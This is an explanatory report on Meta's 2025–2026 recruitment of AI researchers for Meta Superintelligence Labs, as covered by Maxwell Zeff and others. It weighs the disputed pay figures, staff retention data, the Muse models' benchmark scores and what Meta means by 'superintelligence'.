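# Maxwell Zeff's reporting on the AI talent war and Meta Superintelligence Labs

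## What Zeff reported and how Meta staffed its new lab

Maxwell Zeff is a journalist who covers the AI industry. He wrote for Gizmodo and then TechCrunch, and has written for WIRED since November 2025. In the summer of 2025, he was one of several reporters following Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, as it hired researchers away from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies. Meta hired them for a new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), which it announced on 30 June 2025. Superintelligence means AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental work, though companies define it loosely. The competition for these researchers, often called the AI talent war, is mostly between frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

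TechCrunch hired Zeff in July 2024 to cover AI and consumer news, as Roush noted in *TechCrunch hires Zeff as a senior writer* (2024). On 13 November 2025, WIRED's executive editor, Brian Barrett, told staff in a memo that Zeff would cover the business of AI from the following Monday. Roush published the memo in *Wired hires features editor, AI reporter* (2025).

Those dates help sort out the credits, which are easy to mix up. The hiring story most clearly by Zeff is TechCrunch's report of 26 June 2025 that Meta had recruited the OpenAI researcher Trapit Bansal. Techmeme, a site that collects technology headlines, credits him in its entry *Meta has hired highly influential OpenAI researcher Trapit Bansal*. Julie Bort and Marina Temkin wrote TechCrunch's piece on Meta's signing bonuses, and Zoë Schiffer wrote WIRED's July reports on the size of the offers, according to Siegler in *$100M AI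 Signing Bonuses*. WIRED's 2025 stories about the first people to quit the new lab also ran before Zeff joined WIRED's staff.

Zeff's later beat at WIRED includes moves between labs, which have continued. Luke Metz, a cofounder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). By August he had joined MSL, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

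### How Meta formed the lab

Meta went into the summer of 2025 behind its rivals. Llama 4, the family of language models it released that April, fell short of expectations, and the company repeatedly delayed the largest version, Behemoth. Jackson recounted in *Meta's New Superintelligence Division* (2025) that experts also noticed that the Llama 4 model on a popular public leaderboard differed from the one Meta had released. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, personally took charge of recruiting. He met researchers at his homes and rearranged Meta's headquarters to put the new team near his office, according to newspaper reports that CNN relayed.

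Zuckerberg's most expensive recruit was Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old founder and chief executive of Scale AI, which labels and produces data for training AI models. On 12 June 2025 Scale AI announced that Wang was leaving to work for Zuckerberg and that Meta was making a large investment in the company, but it did not disclose the price. Two unnamed people told Reuters that Meta had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company, a figure repeated in SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang departs to join Meta* (2025). Sources cited in Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) put the price at around $15 billion in cash, for shares without voting rights.

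The deal valued Scale at a little over $29 billion, and 49% of $29.2 billion is $14.3 billion, so the Reuters figure fits the valuation better than the round number does. On 30 July, Meta (2025) published quarterly accounts showing that it had spent $15.1 billion on stakes in privately held companies, compared with $7 million in the same quarter a year earlier. Meta did not name Scale in that line, and the total may include other stakes, so the accounts support the size of the deal but do not establish its exact price.

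Meta was paying largely for Wang. Only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were due to follow him, and Scale continued to operate as a separate company. Fortune (2025) reported that Wang kept his seat on Scale's board. Axios compared the arrangement with earlier deals in which Microsoft and Google hired the leaders of the chatbot startups Inflection AI and Character.AI without buying either company outright.

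Zuckerberg explained the new structure to his staff in a memo on 30 June, which Fortune (2025) obtained and printed in full. MSL would bring together the teams that build Meta's Llama models, the product teams and the company's long-standing research group, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research). It would also include a small new lab to develop the next generation of models and "get to the frontier in the next year or so". A small team called TBD Lab now does this work and includes most of the highly paid recruits; Free Press Journal's *Top-Paid Meta AI Researcher Andrew Tulloch Exits Company* (2026) places it within Wang's division. Wang became Meta's chief AI officer and head of MSL. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, joined him to run AI products and applied research. Zuckerberg said the aim was "personal superintelligence for everyone", by which he means that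 each person would have their own very capable AI.

### The recruits

News of the hires came out over about a week. On 25 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Meta had hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, three computer vision specialists who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office only the previous winter after leaving Google DeepMind. Beyer himself confirmed the move on X the next day, as Gerut reported in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water* (2025).

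Zeff's story on Bansal appeared that same day and was at first less well sourced. *Meta reportedly recruits four former OpenAI researchers to its superintelligence lab* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) attributes the news to a single source, whom TechCrunch did not name. *Meta recruits top OpenAI talent to build new reasoning models* (Gülen, 2025) also cites an OpenAI spokesperson as confirming it. Four days later Zuckerberg confirmed the hire in writing, listing Bansal first among the recruits, and Bansal wrote on X that he was "thrilled to be joining", in a post quoted by The American Bazaar (2025). Until then, readers had to rely on Zeff's judgement of his source and on the spokesperson's word, though OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent the loss of a senior researcher.

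On Saturday 28 June, Bloomberg reported that Meta had signed four more people from OpenAI the day before: Shengjia Zhao, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi and Hongyu Ren. The Information had published the news earlier that day, and Fortune carried Bloomberg's story. Bloomberg's sources were again anonymous, Meta declined to comment and none of the four replied. Cheng Lu, an OpenAI engineer, called the departures a "huge loss" in a post he later deleted, according to The Decoder (2025). Zuckerberg confirmed all four hires in his memo that Monday.

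These people had experience with reasoning models, which Meta was missing. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in steps before it answers. Developers train it largely by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its intermediate steps. Training rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer by adjusting the model's parameters so that it takes similar steps more often. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, prompted other companies to develop many similar systems. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had all released reasoning models, but Meta had released none.

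Papers outline the method, but much of the practical knowledge (which problems to train on, how to check answers, how to keep a long training run from going wrong) probably sits with people who have done it. Bansal had helped start OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning with OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever. In the memo, Zuckerberg credited him with pioneering its use on chains of thought, the written steps just described. According to the memo's one-line biographies, eight of the eleven recruits had worked on reasoning at their previous companies: six of the seven from OpenAI and both of those from Google's Gemini team. This suggests Meta was recruiting for experience with reasoning, not simply collecting famous names.

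Zhao fits the same pattern, having worked on the original ChatGPT and been among the twenty-odd "foundational researchers" OpenAI listed for o1. On 25 July Zuckerberg named him chief scientist of MSL, writing that Zhao had cofounded the lab and had been its lead scientist "from day one". Wagner (2025) writes in *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* that Zhao reports to Wang, but The Decoder's *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta’s Superintelligence Labs* has him reporting to Zuckerberg. Yann LeCun, who already held the title of chief scientist at Meta, kept it for FAIR only and would report to Wang. The June memo does not mention safety work, meaning the research, testing and rules intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Zhao came a little nearer to the subject in his own post, quoted by VentureBeat, where he looked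 forward to building artificial superintelligence and "aligning it to empower people".

Published counts of the OpenAI recruits range from four to more than a dozen, but they conflict less than they seem to. The four that SiliconANGLE reported on 26 June were Bansal and the Zurich researchers. Bloomberg reported four others on 28 June, bringing the total to eight. Zuckerberg listed seven former OpenAI people on 30 June, adding Huiwen Chang and Ji Lin but leaving out Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai, an omission that Jackson noticed at the time. Including those three brings the total to ten. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, a July article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also gave ten for OpenAI, and counted at least sixteen new scientists and engineers from all companies. By 26 July Bloomberg was reporting "more than a dozen" former OpenAI employees, who may not all have been researchers.

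The other companies lost fewer people. Of the memo's remaining four recruits, two came from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from Sesame, which makes AI hardware. These totals also vary by source. The DeepLearning.AI article counts the Sesame recruit, Johan Schalkwyk, as a loss for Google, where he had earlier been a senior engineer.

### The argument over pay

What Meta paid these people is much harder to establish than whom it hired, partly because the public argument confused signing bonuses with shares that vest. A signing bonus is money a company pays someone for joining. Vesting is the schedule on which an employee comes to own promised shares, usually over four years. A $100 million signing bonus arrives at the start, while $100 million in shares vesting evenly over four years comes to $25 million a year, before any change in the share price. A researcher who leaves after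 one year gets only a quarter of those shares. Companies like paying in vesting shares because it helps retention, the percentage of hires still at the company after a given time.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set off the dispute on 17 June, on a podcast hosted by his brother. He said Meta was making giant offers to many of his staff: "$100 million signing bonuses, more than that comp per year". He was in a position to know something, since employees with offers tend to ask for a counter-offer, but he also had reasons to cite a big number. When someone on X suggested that Altman had spread the figure so that candidates with smaller offers would feel cheated, Beyer replied that it had been "a brilliant move". Altman's claim is decent evidence that large offers existed and that they worried him, but poor evidence of how Meta had structured them.

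Altman had added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far. Fortune (2025) called him at least partially incorrect by 30 June, although that depends on who counts as "best".

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied for the company at an internal meeting on 26 June whose contents leaked to The Verge. He told employees that Altman was "just being dishonest", as quoted in *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’* (Shibu, 2025). He said the market was hot, but "not that hot". He objected to the idea that Meta was making such offers to everyone, and to the term "sign-on bonus", saying the terms were "all these different things". In a fuller version of the remarks that Siegler published later, Bosworth also called the claim a lie, then conceded that a small number of leadership roles "command a premium". He was speaking to engineers who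 earned far less than the newcomers, which may explain the emphasis. He did not deny that some packages reached $100 million in total.

Beyer's denial is more direct but narrower. He called it "fake news" that he and his two colleagues were getting $100 million. He has direct knowledge only of his own contract, and Altman had not tied his figure to the Zurich researchers.

Newspaper reporters had also been collecting figures. Siegler presented several of them together, and Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) gathered named cases in August.

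| When (2025) | Whose claim | Amount | Form of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | New York Times, in Siegler | Seven to nine figures, to dozens of researchers | Whole package |
| 17 June | Altman, in Siegler | $100 million, and more than that per year | Signing bonus plus yearly pay |
| 22 June | Wall Street Journal, in Siegler | $100 million, to some people | Whole package |
| Late June | The Information, in Siegler | Eight figures, plus eight figures a year | Cash signing bonus plus shares |
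| By 2 July | WIRED, in The Decoder | Up to $300 million | Four years, over $100 million of it in the first |
| July | Bloomberg on Ruoming Pang, formerly of Apple, in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* | $200 million | Several years |
| By 6 August | New York Times on Matt Deitke, in Axios | $250 million | Four years, up to $100 million of it in the first |
| By 6 August | Wall Street Journal on Andrew Tulloch, in Axios | Up to $1.5 billion; Meta disputes this | At least six years |

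The press had reported nine-figure packages a week before Altman spoke, so he did not invent the scale of the offers. The Information's account is the most useful for working out how they were structured. Eight figures means $10 million to just under $100 million, so one such bonus plus four years of shares at that annual rate would total between $50 million and $500 million. A package could therefore pass $100 million, or even $300 million, without a $100 million signing bonus. Siegler similarly concluded that a select few had offers worth more than $100 million in total, and that the "signing bonus" was probably a garbled version of that. Two New York Times articles he quotes, both published the same day, differ on the number of offers. One reports that Meta made more than 45 offers to OpenAI researchers, while the other reports that it contacted more than 45 and made formal offers to only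 some of them.

WIRED's report in early July cited several people with direct knowledge of the deals, who described at least ten offers to OpenAI employees at these very high levels, including some shares that would vest immediately. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that such statements were false and that the press had misrepresented the company's pay "all over the place". He gave no figures, so it is unclear whether he was disputing the total, the number of offers or the terms. Bloomberg described different vesting terms, reporting that the shares typically depend on performance and may take longer than the usual four years to vest. Both accounts can be true if Meta negotiated each deal separately. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, DeepLearning.AI's later look back, also mentions payment for the shares that recruits gave up by leaving their old employers, which could easily look like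 a signing bonus to the person receiving it.

Reported offers also don't show what Meta actually paid. According to the earlier DeepLearning.AI article, none of the ten researchers who left OpenAI for Meta had received an offer of $300 million. Several other OpenAI researchers had turned Meta down, in some cases after OpenAI offered them more money and more scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report that SiliconANGLE summarised. Tulloch, a cofounder of Thinking Machines Lab, had not accepted a reported $1.5 billion offer when Axios wrote about it. He later joined Meta, and Albergotti reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) that he was leaving again.

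Even the more cautious figures were far above Meta's normal pay. Fortune (2025) reported in July that the company's research scientists earned between about $305,000 and $581,000 a year. A package of $300 million over four years averages $75 million a year, roughly 130 times the top of that scale. Meta's best-paid executive in 2024, chief operating officer Javier Olivan, received $25.5 million. Bort and Temkin pointed out in TechCrunch that $100 million spread over several years would put a researcher about level with executives like Olivan, which makes it easier to believe than a single payment of that size on arrival.

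Meta has never published the contracts. On 30 July, it told investors to expect employee pay to be the second-largest cause of rising costs in 2026, after data centers and other infrastructure. Pay would rise because Meta would be adding technical staff and paying the people it had hired in 2025 for a full year.

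## Whether high pay can build a lasting research lab

Meta's argument for paying so much depends on the team being small. TBD Lab had about 50 members in September 2025, when Zuckerberg compared it on a podcast to a boat in which everyone has to contribute. He said that one person who fails to pull their weight has a "huge negative effect" on such a group, unlike in most of the company (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*). By the same logic, one exceptional researcher is worth far more there than in a large department.

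Zuckerberg called the lab "a group science project" with a "very flat" structure. He set no deadlines, because nobody knows how long research will take and he thought the recruits were competitive enough without them. Meta also had plenty of computing power, which researchers at smaller companies often have to wait for. The strongest argument for high pay is that it brings proven people together once, and then their colleagues, the computing power and the freedom keep them there.

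Quiroz-Gutierrez also cites a 2011 *Organization Science* study of Wall Street research teams, which found a tipping point beyond which adding high performers made results marginally worse. Stock analysts are only loosely comparable to AI researchers. The claim about deadlines is more open to doubt. In August the Financial Times had reported tension between Zuckerberg and Wang, with Zuckerberg demanding faster progress. Meta dismissed the report as "manufactured tension without basis in fact".

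Altman made the opposing case on the same podcast where he gave the $100 million figure, arguing that a company that emphasizes guaranteed pay over the work and the mission when recruiting will not build a good culture. People who join for the money can leave for a better offer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's offers because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues, according to OODA Loop. But a source told Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* that Amodei was concerned about new people joining Anthropic for the money.

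Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in late 2025 that Meta had tried to recruit half of his direct reports and that all of them had declined. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Inside Silicon Valley’s ‘soup wars’* that, according to Chen, they turned Meta down because they believed in OpenAI's direction and its chances of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. Chen said he had not heard anyone, even those with offers from Meta, say that AGI would be "developed at Meta first".

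Chen was describing his own senior staff, though, and OpenAI had already lost at least ten other researchers to Meta. It had also raised the pay of some who stayed. Chen copied Zuckerberg's habit of delivering soup to people he wanted to hire. Belief in the mission clearly wasn't the only thing helping OpenAI keep and recruit researchers.

The dispute is about whether people hired this way stay and whether they build strong models. These are separate questions, since a team might produce an excellent model and then break up.

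### The first departures

Avi Verma and Ethan Knight returned to OpenAI in August 2025 after less than a month each at Meta, according to WIRED reporting summarised in *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (The Decoder, 2025). Rishabh Agarwal announced his exit that week. Chaya Nayak, who had led generative AI work at Meta for years, was also moving to OpenAI.

Only two of these four departures are much use for judging the summer's hiring, because Nayak was a longtime employee and Agarwal had joined from Google DeepMind in April, before the lab existed. Meta's spokesman Dave Arnold confirmed that Knight had left TBD Lab but said Verma and Agarwal had been in the wider superintelligence organisation. That distinction matters because most of the expensive recruits are in TBD Lab, though The Decoder called it "PR hair-splitting". Agarwal's own account fits Arnold's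 poorly. In a post quoted in Christian's *The AI Researchers That Mark Zuckerberg Lured to Work for Him*, he wrote of a tough decision "not to continue with the new Superintelligence TBD lab".

Meta also told WIRED that during an intense recruiting drive it was normal for some people to stay in their current job rather than start a new one. That might describe Verma, if he never properly started, but not Knight, who had worked in the lab and resigned. Agarwal praised the lab's "talent and compute density" and said he wanted "a different kind of risk". Since neither Verma nor Knight gave a public reason, their exits are weak evidence about pay or culture.

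Shengjia Zhao's near-departure may be more telling. The Financial Times reported that he threatened to return to OpenAI and went as far as signing the paperwork. According to its four sources, Meta responded by giving him the title of chief scientist. Andy Stone repeated Meta's position that Zhao had held a leading role from the start. Both accounts can be true, because Meta could have tried to keep Zhao by formalising a role he already held. If the sources were right, a large pay package was not enough to hold one of the lab's leaders for even two months.

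The much larger organisation around Zuckerberg's flat team of 50 was also unsettled. Three people told Huang that Meta was planning its fourth restructuring of AI work in six months (*Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*). The new plan would split the division into TBD Lab, a product group, an infrastructure group and FAIR. The Wall Street Journal reported a hiring freeze the same month.

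### The strain with Scale AI

Also in August 2025, TechCrunch reported problems between Meta and Scale AI. According to the summary in *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, a casilli.fr blog post hostile to Scale, Meta found Scale's data below the promised standard and turned to two competitors, Mercor and Surge. Ruben Mayer, a former Scale executive, left Meta within two months.

The post includes no response from Meta, Scale or Mayer, who may well dispute its account. A large AI company has good reasons to buy data from several suppliers, so using them would not by itself show that the partnership had failed. But if the complaint about quality was accurate, the deal had brought Meta a leader for its lab without meeting its need for good training data.

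### Why a list of departures cannot measure retention

Retention depends on how many people a company hired as well as how many left. A list of departures omits the people who stayed and usually some of those who left. Knight was one of about 50 people on a team, or 2%. He was a far smaller share of the thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers whom Wang oversaw by that August, according to Fortune (2025).

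News coverage also skews the list, because reporters write about famous researchers who quit after three weeks, rather than those who are still there a year later. A fair test would take a fixed group, such as the eleven people Zuckerberg named in his June memo, and check how many were still there at a set date. Knight, Verma, Agarwal and Tulloch were not among those eleven.

The best-known comparison of staff retention between companies comes from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), whose software tracks the careers of more than 650 million professionals. SignalFire published its figures on 20 May 2025, before MSL existed. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, they show the share of employees hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still with the company two years later. Fortune (2025) described the group as people hired over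 the previous two years, which is harder to reconcile with a two-year measure.

SignalFire put Meta's two-year retention rate at 64%, the lowest of the four companies. At that rate, if 50 people joined Meta together, 18 would leave within two years. Even at Anthropic's rate of 80%, ten would leave. A handful of exits in TBD Lab's first year would therefore be ordinary for the industry.

Two later sets of figures count how many people a company hires for each person it loses. One came from SignalFire in the summer of 2025. The other, from the British firm Zeki Data, appears in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Zeki used public information, compiled in August 2026, on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It left out managers and executives and may have undercounted staff.

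| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per engineer lost, 2025 (SignalFire, in OODA Loop) | Arrivals per departure, 2025 unless noted (Zeki, in Nolan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 |
| Google | 78% (DeepMind only) | 1.17 | About 2 (DeepMind only, third quarter of 2026) |

The ratios compare hires with departures, so they don't show what share of staff stayed. A company of 1,000 people that hires 300 and loses 100 has a ratio of 3 to 1, and so does a company of 100 that hires 60 and loses 20, but the first lost 10% of its staff and the second 20%. A company that hires quickly can have a high ratio despite heavy losses, while an established company that has stopped growing will have a low one even if few people leave. The two figures for Anthropic also differ widely, perhaps because the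 firms counted different jobs over different periods, which is another reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

Still, all three measures rank Anthropic above OpenAI and OpenAI above Meta. Anthropic's lead is the best statistical support for the argument about mission, since its chief executive had refused to match Meta's pay. But Anthropic was also growing quickly, and Axios found that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before either company went public. Both the mission and the prospect of getting rich may have attracted people to Anthropic. None of the measures isolates the people Meta hired for its new lab.

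### Other labs lost people too

Thinking Machines Lab, started by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, also lost researchers who had helped found it, which suggests that Meta's pay was not the main problem. The company had raised about $2 billion in July 2025, but Tulloch, one of its cofounders, left for Meta late that year. In January 2026 OpenAI rehired two more cofounders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, along with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. WIRED, by then Zeff's employer, was among the outlets that reported on the moves.

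Murati and OpenAI gave different accounts of Zoph's exit. Murati told staff that her company had dismissed him for "unethical conduct", according to the publication Core Memory. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, wrote in a memo reported by Bloomberg that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct, and said elsewhere that his hiring had been in progress for several weeks. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report both accounts in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, and neither company nor Zoph would comment to them on the record.

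According to The Decoder, a source also told WIRED that Zoph had passed confidential information to competitors. The misconduct allegations are disputed and come from unnamed sources, while OpenAI had an interest in defending someone it was hiring. The two sides agree that Murati fired him but disagree about why.

A former OpenAI researcher in contact with Thinking Machines employees told Kahn and Goldman that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and described "insane packages" from OpenAI. The researcher also mentioned frustration over the startup's unclear product plans, but said the company had recently resolved those problems. Kahn and Goldman also suggest that limited access to computing power may have played a part. The researcher's account is one outsider's view, but it counts against the idea that OpenAI competes mainly on conviction while Meta competes on money.

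The two cofounders left OpenAI after a short time there. In August 2026, Zoph went to Google and Metz went to Meta. Fried reported that Metz would answer to Wang. Metz's arrival showed that Meta could still recruit after a year of bad publicity about departures.

Two weeks later, on 9 September, Tulloch told colleagues he was leaving Meta, according to a Wall Street Journal story retold in Chinese in 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). He had spent 11 years at Meta before leaving for OpenAI in 2023, and his second stint lasted less than a year. He did not say where he was going, and Meta declined to comment.

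Albergotti reported that Tulloch had put off leaving until Meta launched its AI assistant and new family of models, both called Muse, which it announced the day before. Both sides can cite his case. He stayed until the work was released, which is roughly what Meta was paying for, but even one of the largest offers in the industry did not keep him there long. Nobody has published what Meta eventually paid him, so the amount he gave up by leaving is unknown.

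Google DeepMind seems to be losing staff for reasons besides pay. Zeki calculated that in the spring of 2023 DeepMind was hiring about 12 people for each one it lost, and that by the summer of 2026 this had fallen to about two. Of those who left in the year before the study, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Current and former staff told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, but also about low morale and the shares they could get at companies preparing to go public. One former engineer said that people who had joined a research lab "were asked to build products for Google". Meta could face the same complaint if TBD Lab shifts from research towards products.

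Short stays are therefore a problem for the whole industry. They harm long research projects, which depend on people who know each other and remember what the team has already tried. Meta differs mainly in how much it was initially willing to pay.

### What the lab has built

Meta has done better on the quality of its models. Muse Spark, the new lab's first model, scored 52 in April 2026 on the Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. Only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored higher. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier. These figures come from *Muse Spark* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, the independent testing company that produces the index. Artificial Analysis also found the model weaker at agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps. Meta gave the company early access, but the company ran the tests itself.

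Meta then released improved versions quickly. By September, Muse Spark 1.3 had scored 62 on the index at its highest setting, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (66) and Claude Opus 5 (63). That setting was available only to selected partners. The public version scored 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost $0.55 per test task compared with Sol's $0.95, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). Some of the tests in the index had changed since April, so Meta's rise from fourth to third place is a more reliable comparison than its ten-point gain.

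The following month Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a much harder index, 60% of which uses private test questions or answers. Companies cannot easily train a model to do well on questions they have never seen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. Google's best model scored 50, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. Meta's newer Muse Wonder scored 44 (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026).

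Muse Spark 1.3 now scores 37 in Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3*, down from 62. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, fell slightly more when the index changed, from 60 to 32, so Muse Spark's fall was not a collapse or proof that Meta had tuned its model to public tests. Meta's position slipped largely because its rivals had released better models. Muse Wonder was also expensive to run, at $6.95 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 for $1.27.

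Meta still led one of the index's nine tests, GDP.pdf, with another version of Muse Wonder, and its small model, Muse Ember, matched Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 at about a third of the cost.

It is uncertain how much the expensive recruits contributed to this, because Meta also had thousands of other staff and a great deal of computing power. But Meta had no reasoning model before it hired people who knew how to build one, and within ten months it had a competitive one. The lab reached the frontier in September 2026, roughly on the schedule in Zuckerberg's June 2025 memo, but by November it was 14 points behind the leader's October score.

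## Superintelligence as a company's stated goal

Zuckerberg planned to catch up with rival models first, but he named the lab after a much more distant goal. In the June 2025 memo, he told staff that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and that Meta was "uniquely positioned to deliver superintelligence to the world" because it could build more computing power than smaller labs. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, noted that the word has no agreed formal definition, though it usually sets a higher bar than AGI.

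### What the word means

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg explained the idea at more length in Meta's public letter *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and that the improvement was slow but "undeniable". This is the closest the letter comes to a testable claim, but he didn't say which systems had improved, at what, or by how much. As written, the claim could arguably include an engineer using a language model to tidy up the code that trains the next one.

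Most of the letter describes what people would do with the technology. Everyone would have an AI that knows them deeply and helps them reach their goals and "be a better friend". Glasses that see and hear what the wearer does would become the main computing devices. Zuckerberg contrasted this with others in the industry who, he wrote, wanted to use superintelligence for "automating all valuable work" and leave humanity on a dole. VentureBeat read that as a criticism of OpenAI. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg shares a confusing vision for AI 'superintelligence'* complained that he promised help for humanity without explaining how it would happen.

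"Personal superintelligence" combines a claim about how capable an AI is with a claim about who gets to use it. A company can give a fairly ordinary assistant to a billion people and make a lot of progress on access without making any on capability.

Altman used "superintelligence" to mean something labs would discover. He told CNBC in August 2025 that companies hoped their recruits knew how to find "the remaining ideas to get to superintelligence", which he expected to be a handful of algorithmic ideas, according to Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*. But he didn't say what a system would have to do to qualify either, or how anyone would know that the last idea had been found. Later that year, his colleague Mark Chen talked about AGI instead when expressing doubt about Meta's chances.

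Zuckerberg returned to the subject in August 2026. His essay *The Future is for Everyone* predicted that people would be using "superintelligence beyond human capacity" within a few years. That phrase only loosely defines the term, since a pocket calculator already exceeds human capacity at arithmetic. His examples ranged from new drugs to an agent that plans baking sessions with his daughter. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 55 uses of "superintelligence" in the essay's 6,542 words but found no benchmark or target date for any AI system.

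*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes two critics who seemed to interpret the essay differently. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, was thinking of superintelligence in the usual sense and asked how anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future had a consumer product in mind, and worried that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI systems that Meta had designed. Zuckerberg's essay supports either interpretation.

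### Three readings of the goal

Wang presented superintelligence as a real research aim that required speed. In an August 2025 email to staff, which Business Insider published, he wrote that a new structure would let Meta "reach superintelligence with more velocity over the long term". Meta did not confirm the email for *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman, 2025). Mike Proulx, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Goldman that Meta was focused on building the most powerful models, "period", and that the goal gave the company something to rally around.

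Altman thought the companies were betting on a "medium-sized handful of people", and he doubted the bet. He guessed that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people could do this kind of work, while some companies had decided to "go after a few shiny names". He had an obvious reason to play down the value of researchers he was losing. OpenAI was also making some of the same bet by adjusting its pay to keep such people.

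Goldman saw the goal as an extension of Meta's product business. Advertising brings in nearly all of the company's revenue, and a personal AI that keeps people engaged fits that business well. Daniel Newman, chief executive of the research firm Futurum Group, liked Meta's prospects partly because the company depended less on research than on using AI to attract more daily users.

The August 2025 reorganisation fits all three readings. It created four groups, covering research, training, products and infrastructure, whose leaders all reported to Wang. A company racing towards superintelligence would need all four, but so would one that mainly wanted a better assistant in WhatsApp.

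### The computing bet

Meta's spending on computing is stronger evidence of its intentions. Its capital spending goes largely to data centers and the chips inside them. Witman (2026) reported in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that this spending was $72.2 billion in 2025 and that Meta expects it to be between $130 billion and $145 billion in 2026.

In October 2026, Zuckerberg and Wang described the decision on the podcast of John Collison, a cofounder of the payments company Stripe. In the transcript, *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg recalls that at the end of 2025 they were excited about the team's progress but had not yet seen the models. They were about to write a check for "like $100 billion, $200 billion", and he asked, "Alex, are you sure this is going to work?" Wang said Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, had repeatedly taken him aside to warn that failure would be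 "very, very bad in financial terms". Zuckerberg gave the sum off the cuff, and the headline of Dina (2026), *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*, makes it sound firmer than it was.

Meta's finances were strained, though. Its free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital spending, fell from $8.55 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $784 million a year later, according to PPC Land.

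These figures also help explain the researchers' pay. If all 50 or so members of TBD Lab had earned $75 million a year, the yearly average of the $300 million package that WIRED reported, the total would have been $3.75 billion, less than 3% of the lowest estimate for capital spending in 2026. Almost certainly, not all of them did. But someone who can make an enormous training run slightly more efficient, or stop it from failing, could be worth $75 million a year without knowing how to build superintelligence.

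Zuckerberg and Wang also had an organisational reason for wanting few people. Two days after they first discussed Meta's problems in April 2025, Wang sent Zuckerberg a memo arguing that "talent density" mattered most. Zuckerberg has since admitted that he organised Llama 4 like Instagram's recommendation system, with hundreds or thousands of people working in parallel, whereas a language model needs a small, close team. 龙's *扎克伯格谈Muse* reports this from a September 2026 interview, in which Zuckerberg also suggested that a big enough computing cluster could reach AGI by brute force. If he is right about that, a handful of undiscovered ideas matters less than Altman supposed.

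Wang's view is closer to Altman's. In 虎嗅网's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of his interview with the podcaster David Senra, he compares research to digging for diamonds, where a few finds account for most of the value, rather than to building a skyscraper.

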